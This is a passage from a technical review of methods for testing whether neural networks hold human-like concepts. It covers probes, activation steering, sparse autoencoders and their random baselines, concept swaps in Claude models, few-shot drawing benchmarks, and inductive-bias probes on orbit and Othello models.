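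The hardest test used pairs of similar sentences on which simple shortcuts fail. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so memorizing words is not enough to tell them apart. In other pairs, the nonsensical sentence had the more closely related words. For example, a microscope, rather than a traveller, funded scientific research. Sentence probability handled the first kind of pair but was systematically wrong on the second, while the difference vectors handled both. This is good evidence that the vectors track something more general than particular words, though the categories came from experts, and ordinary people might classify the sentences differently.

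Lepori and colleagues therefore also compared the vectors with people's answers. They described each sentence by its projections onto three difference vectors and used these three numbers to predict what share of people would choose each category. They predicted every sentence from a fit to the others. Some of the results for Gemma 2 9B, from people who judged only whether an event was possible, look like this:

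| Someone is about to … | People who say "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

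The researchers picked these examples, but the difference vectors also fitted people's answers better across the three data sets as a whole. The vectors were also better at predicting which sentences people would disagree about, even though training a probe on expert labels doesn't guarantee this. Sentence probability is at a disadvantage because it gives only one number per sentence, but sets of three random directions or three principal components also did worse. We can't tell from the fit why people disagree. People who think nobody can stay awake for five days may have the same concept of impossibility as everyone else but different beliefs about sleep.

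The vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events correlated mainly with ratings of how easy a sentence is to imagine. Lepori and colleagues propose that people may use imagination to draw the same distinction. Psychologists could test this proposal without a language model.

### Reading a direction and pushing along it

The next step is to change the activations. It seems natural to push along the direction that the probe reads, but that can change other properties as well. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain why with a simple model from earlier work on vision networks. An activation vector is

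$$x = \alpha s + \beta u,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the concept, $s$ is the direction in which the network writes it, and $\beta u$ is everything unrelated. To read the concept, a probe $w$ has to ignore $u$, so it needs $w \cdot u = 0$ and $w \cdot s = 1$.

Take $s = (1, 0)$ for sentiment and $u = (1, 1)$ for topic, and write the activations as $x = \alpha s + \beta u$. The correct probe for sentiment is $w = (1, -1)$, since $w \cdot x = \alpha + \beta - \beta = \alpha$. But $w = 2s - u$, so adding $w$ to the activations raises sentiment by 2 and lowers topic by 1. A tester who saw the topic change might conclude that the model mixes up the two concepts, when the change came from adding $w$ instead of $s$. To change sentiment alone, we have to push along $s$.

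If sentiment and topic are unrelated in the data, we can estimate $s$ from the probe's output $z = w \cdot x$ as $\text{cov}[x, z]/\text{var}[z]$. The average difference between near misses also estimates $s$, because whatever the two sentences share cancels out. Such a vector is a reasonable choice for an intervention, but it is less reliable for reading the sentiment of a single sentence, since here $s \cdot x = \alpha + \beta$, which also depends on the topic. Comparing the two sentences of a near-miss pair avoids this problem if they have the same $\beta$, so it is an easier test than classifying sentences one at a time.

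Lepori and colleagues tried a small intervention of this kind. They multiplied a difference vector by five and added it to the activations of two models as they completed 30 sentence openings. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words like "spoon". Pushing the activations towards the impossible gave "video game" and "snake", and pushing them towards the inconceivable gave "smile". Other results were less clear. For a sentence about measuring furniture, pushing towards the impossible gave a telescope but also a laser, which would work.

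Across all the openings, the completions became less predictable as Lepori and colleagues pushed towards improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, in that order. However, they compared these completions only with those produced without a push. Any strong disturbance can make a model's text less predictable, so we would also want a comparison with pushes of the same length in random directions. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

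### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that the tester thought of. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, search for candidates without labels. They rely on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has activations, each as a direction, with only a few present at a time. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and rebuilds it as a sum of directions from a large learned list:

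$$x \approx \hat x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j .$$

A feature is one entry in this list. It has a direction $d_j$ and, for each token, an activation $z_j$ that is usually zero. An encoder computes the $z_j$ from $x$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\big].$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total activation of the features. Many newer versions instead limit how many features can be active. The feature list often has 32 times as many entries as the layer has activations, or 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

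An SAE's sparsity penalty can favour features that do not match human concepts. Suppose the model represents "animal" and "dog" by orthogonal unit vectors $a$ and $b$, so that a text about a dog has the activations $a + b$. An SAE with separate features for "animal" and "dog" needs an activation of 1 on each, which gives a penalty of 2. An SAE whose dog feature points along $(a+b)/\sqrt 2$ reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of only $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Minimising the penalty therefore leaves an "animal" feature that responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. It is easy to miss because the examples that activate the feature most strongly will all be animals.

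An SAE can also split a concept across multiple features. It might represent positive sentiment with one feature for praise of films, another for praise of food, and several more. Each may respond only to positive text, but changing one leaves most of the concept unchanged.

To match features with concepts, researchers usually read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common, or have a language model do it. They can also start from labelled examples and look for the features that best separate them, or change features and observe the output. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines such tests into a benchmark that also covers absorption and the removal of misleading correlations and of knowledge.

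The automated descriptions deserve some caution, because a high test score doesn't show that a description has the right boundaries if the test includes few or no passages about closely related concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also uses a common version of the test, in which GPT-4o-mini describes a feature from up to 15 passages. A second copy then reads the description and guesses which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Fifty of them do, and the other fifty are random passages that don't. Suppose a feature responds only to dogs but is described as "animals". If two of the random passages mention other animals, the second copy will make two mistakes and score 98 per cent. If all fifty were about cats and horses, it would score 50 per cent.

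### Comparing sparse autoencoders with random ones

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each example. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all true features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them.

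In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the true features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Many different lists can rebuild the same activations fairly well. The same difficulty prevented us from recovering size and position from pictures alone. TopK's success in the easy case shows that the choice of method matters, but its results in the harder case suggest that SAEs will often miss rare concepts.

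For real language models, the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. In one baseline, the directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns. In another, the encoder's weights stay random while the directions and activation thresholds learn. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The headline results were close:

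| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted baseline | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Guessing from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Reading a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Editing one fact and keeping others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The last column matters most for editing. It reports a test in which researchers try to change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The score averages success at making the change and success at preserving the other attributes. An edit that did nothing would therefore score 0.50, with 0 for the change and 1 for preservation.

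These results seriously weaken the case for treating high scores as proof that an SAE has found a model's concepts. But they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because the soft-frozen baseline can learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter baselines did less well. Completely random directions gave an editing score of 0.57 to 0.62, roughly a third to a half of the way from doing nothing to the ordinary SAE's 0.72 to 0.74. They also explained much less variance, 0.58 to 0.60.

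When a concept is read from one feature, however, completely random directions matched the ordinary SAE at one sparsity level, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features, since the best of many random features will match a concept by chance, as with the MCC of random codes. A tester who reports the best feature for a concept should therefore also report the best one from a random SAE of the same size.

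### Recovering known concepts and changing one at a time

Mueller and colleagues used their sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic to compare SAEs with probes on two language models. Probes tracked the concepts much better than the best single SAE features, at least until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. A probe is therefore the better starting point for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

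Most SAE features responded to only one of the four concepts, and a simple probe could predict all four from the features together. But predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features, an example of the splitting described above.

The researchers then changed the feature that correlated best with each value and measured the effect on all the others, using probes on the model's last layer. They defined selectivity as

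$$\frac{|\text{change in the target value}|}{\sum |\text{changes in the values of other concepts}|},$$

with all changes in log-odds. If a feature for positive sentiment changes positive sentiment by 2 and each of the eight values of voice, tense and topic by 0.5, its selectivity is $2/4 = 0.5$.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the model and the training data. The target usually changed in the intended direction, but unrelated concepts often changed too. The selectivity scores look worse than they are because the denominator is a sum of seven to nine values. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.25 means that the target changed about twice as much as the average other value. This is still far from changing one concept at a time, and the scores that measure how specifically features respond did not predict it.

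When Mueller and colleagues changed two features together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so interference between features does not explain the side effects. Each feature affected several concepts by itself. However, they set each feature to five times its highest normal activation, and smaller changes might have had fewer side effects. They also measured the effects with probes, which may respond to changes that a reader of the model's text would not notice.

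The gap between reading latents and changing them also has a more general cause. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. A person who can recognise sarcasm can usually also produce it, so it is natural to speak of one concept, but in a model a tester may need to find two sets of features and show that they are connected.

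### Deriving what a concept should look like

SAEs start from a guess about how models store features. *Concept Component Analysis* starts instead from its assumption that hidden variables, such as tense, produce the text, and derives what a model trained to predict the next token should represent. Under certain conditions, its activations are approximately

$$x \approx A\,\ell + b,$$

where $\ell$ lists the logarithms of the probabilities of every value of every concept, given the text so far. The matrix $A$ mixes these values together, and the method tries to undo the mixing.

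A feature value near zero therefore means that the concept is present, whereas in an SAE it means that the concept is absent. For example, if a text has a 0.99 probability of being in the past tense, the value for "past" is $\ln 0.99 \approx -0.01$ and the value for "present" is $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$. For this reason, the method applies its sparsity penalty to the probabilities and not to the values themselves.

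The derivation gives testers a more precise prediction than an SAE does. A past-tense feature should rise and fall with the log-probability that the text is in the past tense, so people's judgments of ambiguous sentences could test it. But one condition of the theory is that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, so the theory is least reliable for ambiguous sentences. Many ways of undoing the mixing also fit the same activations, and the method, like SAEs, relies on sparsity to choose between them. *Concept Component Analysis* reports better results than SAEs in comparisons with probes and on a task that covers 113 data sets. Results on the same tests for versions with frozen random parts would be useful.

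### Swapping one country for another

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which studies Anthropic's Claude models, provides the strongest recent evidence that a model uses one representation for several purposes. For each token in the vocabulary, such as "France", the researchers look for the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They compute how a small change in the layer's activations affects the final layer, then average this over 1,000 prompts. Averaging keeps the direction's general effect and removes most of what is specific to a particular sentence. This method finds directions without using labelled examples or sparsity.

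To replace France with China, they take the two directions $v_F$ and $v_C$ as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute how much of each the activations $h$ contain, $c = V^{\dagger} h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two numbers:

$$h' = h + V(\tilde c - c),$$

where $\tilde c$ is $c$ with its entries swapped. If the activations contain 3 units of France and 0.5 of China, they contain 0.5 and 3 afterwards. Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same.

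In one example, the researchers made the same swap, from France to China, in several prompts asking for facts about France. The model's answer changed from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, and from Europe to Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that the currency became the yuan. Training a probe for "France" would have shown only that the activations represent the country. The swap shows that several later computations use that representation, and that each gives an answer suited to the new country.

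This doesn't always work. The researchers tried 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The expected answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 trials when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The totals count each answer separately, so they don't show how often all four answers about the same item changed together. That number would be better evidence of whether the model has a single shared concept.

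Gurnee and colleagues also tested concepts that the prompt never mentions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to infer that the animal is a spider and then that spiders have eight legs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the latents changed the answer to six. On 50 such prompts, swaps gave the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in the smallest of three models and 70 per cent in the other two. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of its depth. If the direction for "spider" had already contained the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

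The same paper directly compares token directions with probes. The researchers built a probe for each unspoken intermediate concept, such as "spider", by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each probe's direction into a part made of a few of their token directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from affecting the token directions later on. Most of what a probe reads may therefore have little influence on the answer.

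A model can also use a concept for some tasks and not for others. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in a model's activations while it answered questions about a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" showed up in the activations about equally often in all these tasks, so no readout could have predicted the difference. The result comes from only eight passages, but it is a good reason to test several uses of a concept before claiming that a model has it.

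Anthropic argues that the four answers about France must come from one shared representation, since editing one of several separate copies would have changed at most one answer. This does not quite follow, because the researchers made the swap at every token and across a range of layers, which could have changed several copies at once if they pointed in a similar direction. Making the swap at a single token and layer would be a stricter test.

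The method also favors concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it will miss many that take several words to express or that people use without naming. Swaps often failed for number words. The model may compute with numbers in some other way, or it may use a direction that doesn't match the token. Every answer in the China example was correct, but these experiments did not compare the model with people. Someone who knows China's capital, language and currency can also say which countries resemble it, and the same intervention could test whether the model judges these similarities as people do. After China is swapped in for France, the model should pick the odd one out of France, Japan and Brazil as people would from China, Japan and Brazil.

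### Concepts missing from generated images

Researchers have also used SAEs to find out which concepts image generators leave out. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues took captioned photographs and generated new pictures from each caption using PixArt, Kandinsky and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They then passed the photographs and the generated pictures through DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, and used an SAE with 32,000 features to describe its activations.

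For each feature $k$, they compared its average activation in generated pictures, $\bar z_k^{\text{gen}}$, with its average in photographs, $\bar z_k^{\text{real}}$:

$$\delta(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar z_k^{\text{gen}} - \bar z_k^{\text{real}})}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the averages are equal. If a feature averages 3 in photographs and 0.5 in generated pictures, its score is about 0.08. The researchers called a concept suppressed if its score was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Palm trees and background wood textures appeared too often.

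This procedure can find gaps that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't directly test the generators' own latents. The features come from DINOv2, and the procedure treats the generators as black boxes that turn captions into pictures. A generator might represent bird feeders well but rarely draw them because the captions don't mention them. DINOv2 might also respond less to a generated bird feeder than to a photographed one, even if people recognise both. Prompting the generators explicitly for bird feeders and showing people the results would help separate these explanations.

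The cut-offs also depend on the scale of the activations. With the current formula, a score below 0.1 requires the average to fall by at least 2.2. If a feature has an activation of 10 in one per cent of photographs and 0 in the rest, its average is only 0.1. A generator that never drew the concept would then score 0.48, which looks almost perfect. For rare concepts, it would be better to compare how often the feature is active and to have people check a sample of the pictures in which it is active.

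## Testing what a model learns and generates from a few examples

People use concepts to learn new things from very little evidence. After seeing a single electric scooter, most people can recognise others and draw one that looks different. One example doesn't determine which features matter, so people rely on distinctions they already make. A model also has to generalise from its examples, and how it generalises shows which distinctions its latents make easy to learn.

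Suppose the shapes model has one latent for size and one for horizontal position. We label a small shape on the left, at (0, 0), a "dax" and say that a large shape on the right, at (1, 1), is not one. We can't tell from these examples whether a small shape on the right, at (0, 1), is a dax. A learner that copies the label of the nearest example can't classify it, because both examples are at distance 1 from it. Doubling the size latent makes the dax the nearest example, and doubling the position latent makes the other shape the nearest. A tester can ask people to classify the same shape and compare their answers with the learner's over many such cases.

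### Drawing a character after seeing it once

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) turned this idea into a well-known test using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. People and programs are given one example of an unfamiliar character and draw new examples of it. Judges then try to tell the human drawings from the machine's. The judges did little better than guessing with the researchers' own program. But the researchers had designed that program around pen strokes and the ways they combine, so its success shows that these assumptions are enough for the task, not that a model would discover them on its own.

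A program could also fool the judges by copying the example with a slight wobble. Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, therefore measure two properties of the drawings. Recognisability is the accuracy of a classifier that sees one example of each of 20 characters and decides which one a new drawing shows, so chance is 5 per cent. Diversity is the spread of the drawings of one character. If $f(v_i)$ is a list of features that a vision network computes for drawing $v_i$, and $\bar f$ is the average list, the diversity of $N$ drawings is

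$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(v_i)-\bar f\big)^2}.$$

Copies of the example score high on recognisability and low on diversity, and random scribbles do the opposite. The scores depend on the networks that compute them, but two differently trained networks gave diversity scores that correlated at 0.86 across 150 characters.

GANs produced recognisable drawings that were too similar to each other, while VAEs produced more varied drawings that were harder to recognise. Increasing $\beta$, the VAEs' penalty on information in the latents, steadily reduced diversity. Recognisability rose until $\beta$ was about 2.5 or 3 and then fell. The model closest to people had $\beta = 2.5$ and had learned to summarise several drawings of the same character during training. A stronger penalty often makes latents more disentangled, but it also limits how much detail they carry, so this experiment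 can't show that disentanglement caused the improvement.

Omniglot also underestimates how much people's drawings can vary, because its contributors had to copy each character as accurately as they could. For *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), Boutin, Fel and colleagues built a new dataset from Quick, Draw!, a game in which people have less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. The researchers separated different versions of an object, such as digital clocks and clocks with hands, and kept 665 concepts with 500 drawings each. They trained models on 550 concepts and tested them on the other 115.

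This solves the copying problem but gives people and models different information. The players were given a word and could rely on a lifetime of experience, while each model saw one drawing of a concept that was absent from its training data. The human scores therefore reflect how people draw familiar things, not what they can do after seeing one example. A fairer comparison would use invented objects and give people and models the same single drawing of each.

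### How far a drawing can depart from the example

Boutin and colleagues also measured the originality of each drawing, defined as its distance from the example in a vision network's features. For each concept, they sorted the 500 drawings into ten groups by originality and checked how recognisable the drawings in each group were. At an originality of 0.75, the classifier recognised 96 per cent of human drawings, about 92 per cent of drawings from the best diffusion model and 87 per cent from a simpler one.

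The better model used guidance, which strengthens the influence of the example. At each step, a diffusion model estimates how to change a noisy picture $x$ to make it more plausible. If $s(x \mid y)$ is its estimate when it receives the example $y$, and $s(x)$ its estimate without the example, guidance uses

$$(1+\gamma)\,s(x \mid y) - \gamma\, s(x).$$

Raising $\gamma$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes the example from drawings in general. At $\gamma = 0$, recognisability fell from 97 to 70 per cent as originality rose from 0.4 to 1.15. At $\gamma = 2$, recognisability stayed between 97 and 100 per cent, but originality never exceeded 0.75. No setting made highly original drawings as recognisable as people's.

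People may manage this because they know which features they can change. In an online game, 102 participants marked the parts of a drawing that mattered for recognising it. For a cat's head, they picked the ears, while the diffusion model gave weight to the whole outline. If only the ears matter, the rest of the head can vary freely. But the game rewarded players when a classifier recognised the parts they had uncovered, so the marks may partly reflect what helped the classifier.

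### Constraints on the latent space

Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence about latents in *Latent Representation Matters*. They used latent diffusion models, in which an autoencoder compresses each drawing, here to 128 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to generate those numbers. They kept the diffusion model the same and tested six constraints on the autoencoder's training. They plotted each model by the originality and recognisability of its drawings and measured its distance from the human drawings. For four of the constraints, the table gives the smallest distance reached at any strength tested.

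| Constraint | What it encourages in the latents | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | drawings of a concept lie close to its example | 0.04 |
| Barlow | distorted copies of a drawing have similar latents, and different latents are uncorrelated | 0.08 |
| SimCLR | distorted copies of a drawing lie close together and far from other drawings | 0.12 |
| Classification | a simple classifier can tell the training concepts apart | 0.15 |

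The other two constraints are standard in latent diffusion models. One is the VAE's information penalty, and the other replaces each latent with the nearest entry in a learned list. Even at their best strengths, they produced drawings that were barely more recognisable than those made with no constraint. Combining the prototype constraint with either the information penalty or the Barlow constraint gave the most human-like drawings.

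The comparison slightly favours the prototype constraint. The classifier that measures recognisability was trained with the same kind of objective, which places drawings near their example, so it may be especially accurate on drawings from such a latent space. Boutin and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the same networks score people and models, but models that share the classifier's objective would keep this advantage unless people scored recognisability instead.

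Some independent support comes from maps of which parts of a drawing mattered most to each model. The researchers compared these maps with the parts people had marked. The maps from the model with the prototype constraint matched best, followed by those from the model with the Barlow constraint. The researchers left out the model with the learned list because its maps made no sense.

A model can also have the same position on the plot as people without varying the same features. Suppose people change a cat's body and keep its ears, while a model changes the ears and keeps the body. If both changes have the same average effect on the two scores, the plot shows no difference between their concepts of "cat". Comparing how much particular features vary, such as the shape of the ears, would test for shared concepts more directly.

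### Why good few-shot learning doesn't imply human-like latents

Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a few labelled examples. Human-like latents might help, since people chose the categories. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue on theoretical grounds that human-like latents do help, but that very different latents can too.

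In their argument, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the robin than to the hammer?" The student interprets each answer using its own similarities. If teacher and student disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons, each answer carries at most

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and the number of answers needed grows in proportion to $1/C$. If 20 answers are enough when they agree completely, about 38 are needed when they disagree on 10 per cent of comparisons and about 690 when they disagree on 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, the answers are useless. But at 90 per cent the number is 38 again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them back. Learning should therefore be easiest at very high and very low agreement, which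 gives a U-shaped curve.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether vision networks that agree more with people also learn better from a few examples. They measured how well 491 networks that classify photographs agreed with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, then trained simple classifiers on each network's activations with 1 to 80 examples of each new category. The five networks that agreed most with people learned best, and the five that agreed least did better than five near the average. The same pattern appeared for photographs that most classifiers mislabel. With one measure of agreement, accuracy on these photographs was 60 per cent for the networks that agreed most with people, 10 per cent for the middle group and 31 per cent for those that agreed least.

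The data show a U-shape, but the theory may not explain it. The theoretical curve is lowest where model and people agree on half of the comparisons, whereas the researchers centred their test on the average network's level of agreement. Above the halfway point, the theory predicts that more agreement always helps, so it can produce a U-shape only if the least human-like networks agree with people less than half of the time. All the BEiT models, a family of image transformers, had very low agreement and learned well from few examples, so the good results at low agreement may partly reflect how those models were trained.

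Whatever the cause, these networks show that good few-shot learning doesn't require human-like latents. The mixed latents $w_1$ and $w_2$ show this too, because a learner that relies on distances, or a logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights, has exactly the same few-shot accuracy with them as with separate latents for size and position.

A model can also match people's accuracy while making quite different mistakes. To find out whether it generalises as people do, a tester should compare its individual answers with theirs and include cases like the small shape on the right, where the examples fit more than one answer.

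### Training a model to generalise more like people

Researchers can also try to give a model human-like preferences. Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, do this by defining two items as similar if the same process probably produced both. They start with a probabilistic account of how people think categories produce examples. If $\theta$ describes a category, the generative similarity of two items is

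$$s(x_1,x_2)=\frac{\int p(x_1\mid\theta)\,p(x_2\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of seeing both items if they come from the same category, and the denominator is the probability if each comes from a separate category. Suppose the only feature is whether a shape has right angles, and the share $\theta$ of a category's shapes that have them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For two shapes with right angles, the numerator is $\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta = 1/3$ and the denominator is $1/4$, so the similarity is $4/3$. If only one has right angles, the numerator is $\int_0^1\theta(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 1/6$ and the denominator is still $1/4$, so the similarity is $2/3$. Training then moves the model's activations for similar items closer together and those for dissimilar items further apart.

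Marjieh and colleagues tested this with quadrilaterals. In an earlier study, people and monkeys looked for the odd one out among six shapes, five of which were the same quadrilateral in different sizes and orientations. People made fewer mistakes with regular shapes, such as squares, than with irregular ones. The monkeys' mistakes showed no such pattern, and neither did those of a vision network. After further training with generative similarity, the network made more mistakes with more irregular shapes, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across 11 kinds of quadrilateral. Training it to name the 11 kinds gave a correlation of only 0.47, which could be due to chance.

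A third version of the network learned to give similar activations to a picture and its rotated or cropped copies. It made far fewer mistakes than people did, but the regularity of the shapes had little effect on how often it made them. Its training resembled the task, which also used rotated and rescaled shapes, so it could succeed without any human-like preference for regular shapes. If accuracy had been the only measure, this version would have looked like the best model of human perception.

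In the generative similarity experiment, the researchers specified which shapes had equal sides, equal angles and right angles, using features that psychologists had already linked to human performance. The network learned these distinctions from training, and its similarities then matched people's better, but it didn't discover the distinctions itself. The same method could train the encoder of a generative model, although this network only recognises pictures.

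### Giving an orbit model new tasks

Few-shot learning can also show what a model learned from data when researchers know the rule behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were extremely accurate, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But this accuracy doesn't show whether the transformer predicts orbits with Newton's laws, which explain them through masses, positions and velocities, or by continuing an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

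The researchers therefore gave the model new tasks. Their method, the inductive-bias probe, trains copies of the model on many small data sets that follow a proposed set of states, and checks how each copy generalises. In one of their simpler examples, a walker starts at position 1 on a line with five positions, and the model receives only the walker's moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, train a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences and have it predict the labels of others. They repeat this 100 times, with new random labels each time.

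If the model represents the sequences by position, two sequences that end at the same place should get the same label every time, and sequences that end at different places should often get different ones. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB}=P(\text{same prediction}\mid\text{same state}),\qquad \text{D-IB}=1-P(\text{same prediction}\mid\text{different states}),$$

which the researchers rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. Both scores are necessary, because a model that gives every sequence the same label has a perfect R-IB. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

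For the orbits, each new task was to predict a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state. The researchers also trained it on a small share of the true values of gravitational force, and it predicted the force poorly. When they searched for formulas that fitted its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

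These results are good evidence that the model doesn't readily apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, because a formula search always returns a formula. If the predictions are mostly errors, the formula will describe those errors.

The comparison with the simple method is also uneven. A light planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, so the size of the force can't be worked out from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from every test system in the training data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses, and again failed to recover Newton's law.

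They ran a smaller test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's 450 positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the missing values. Most results were poor. All three models are now old, and even someone who knows Newton's law might fail to guess what the unlabelled numbers were.

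### What the orbit model learned instead

The same researchers tested models trained on moves in Othello, a board game. The transformer was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for these boards and 0.62 for boards that allowed different next moves. This makes sense, because it was trained only to predict moves. People who play Othello can also count the tiles or describe the edges, and these distinctions may be hard to learn from latents that mainly separate boards by their legal moves.

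But a model can score low on the probe even when training has taught it something about the board. With random labels, the trained transformer did no better than an untrained one, scoring 0.70 against 0.71 for R-IB and 0.62 against 0.84 for D-IB. When the task was to say which colour had more tiles, training on moves raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent. Random labels test whether a model identifies exact boards, but with real concepts similar boards usually have the same label, so a tester should include both kinds of task.

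*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of how it received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than tokens for opposite ends of the solar system, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could read positions from the trained tokens with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and that a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters.

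In experiments on simple waves, they measured how this error depends on the number of intervals $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Halving the number of intervals cuts the error by a factor of about 2.5, slightly more than the reduction from doubling the data. The researchers conclude that without an accurate map of positions, the model can't compute distances or forces. This conclusion is too strong, because they probed only the tokens before the transformer had processed them. The model predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must keep the position information in some form, even if that form makes forces hard to learn.

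Their proposed solution supports their case better. They gave the model continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences so that it learned to handle its own small errors. The model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, and they report that it developed representations of Newtonian forces instead. Transformers can therefore learn either description, and an apparent technical detail can decide which. But knowing which law they were looking for helped the researchers choose the restriction.

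Newtonian mechanics is how physicists describe orbits, but many people would simply continue the curve. To compare a model with people in general, a tester would also need to give both the same few labelled orbits and compare how they label new ones. The inductive-bias probe could also use categories from a sorting study as its states, since it works with any states the tester can specify.

### Why a short test can certify a person but not a model

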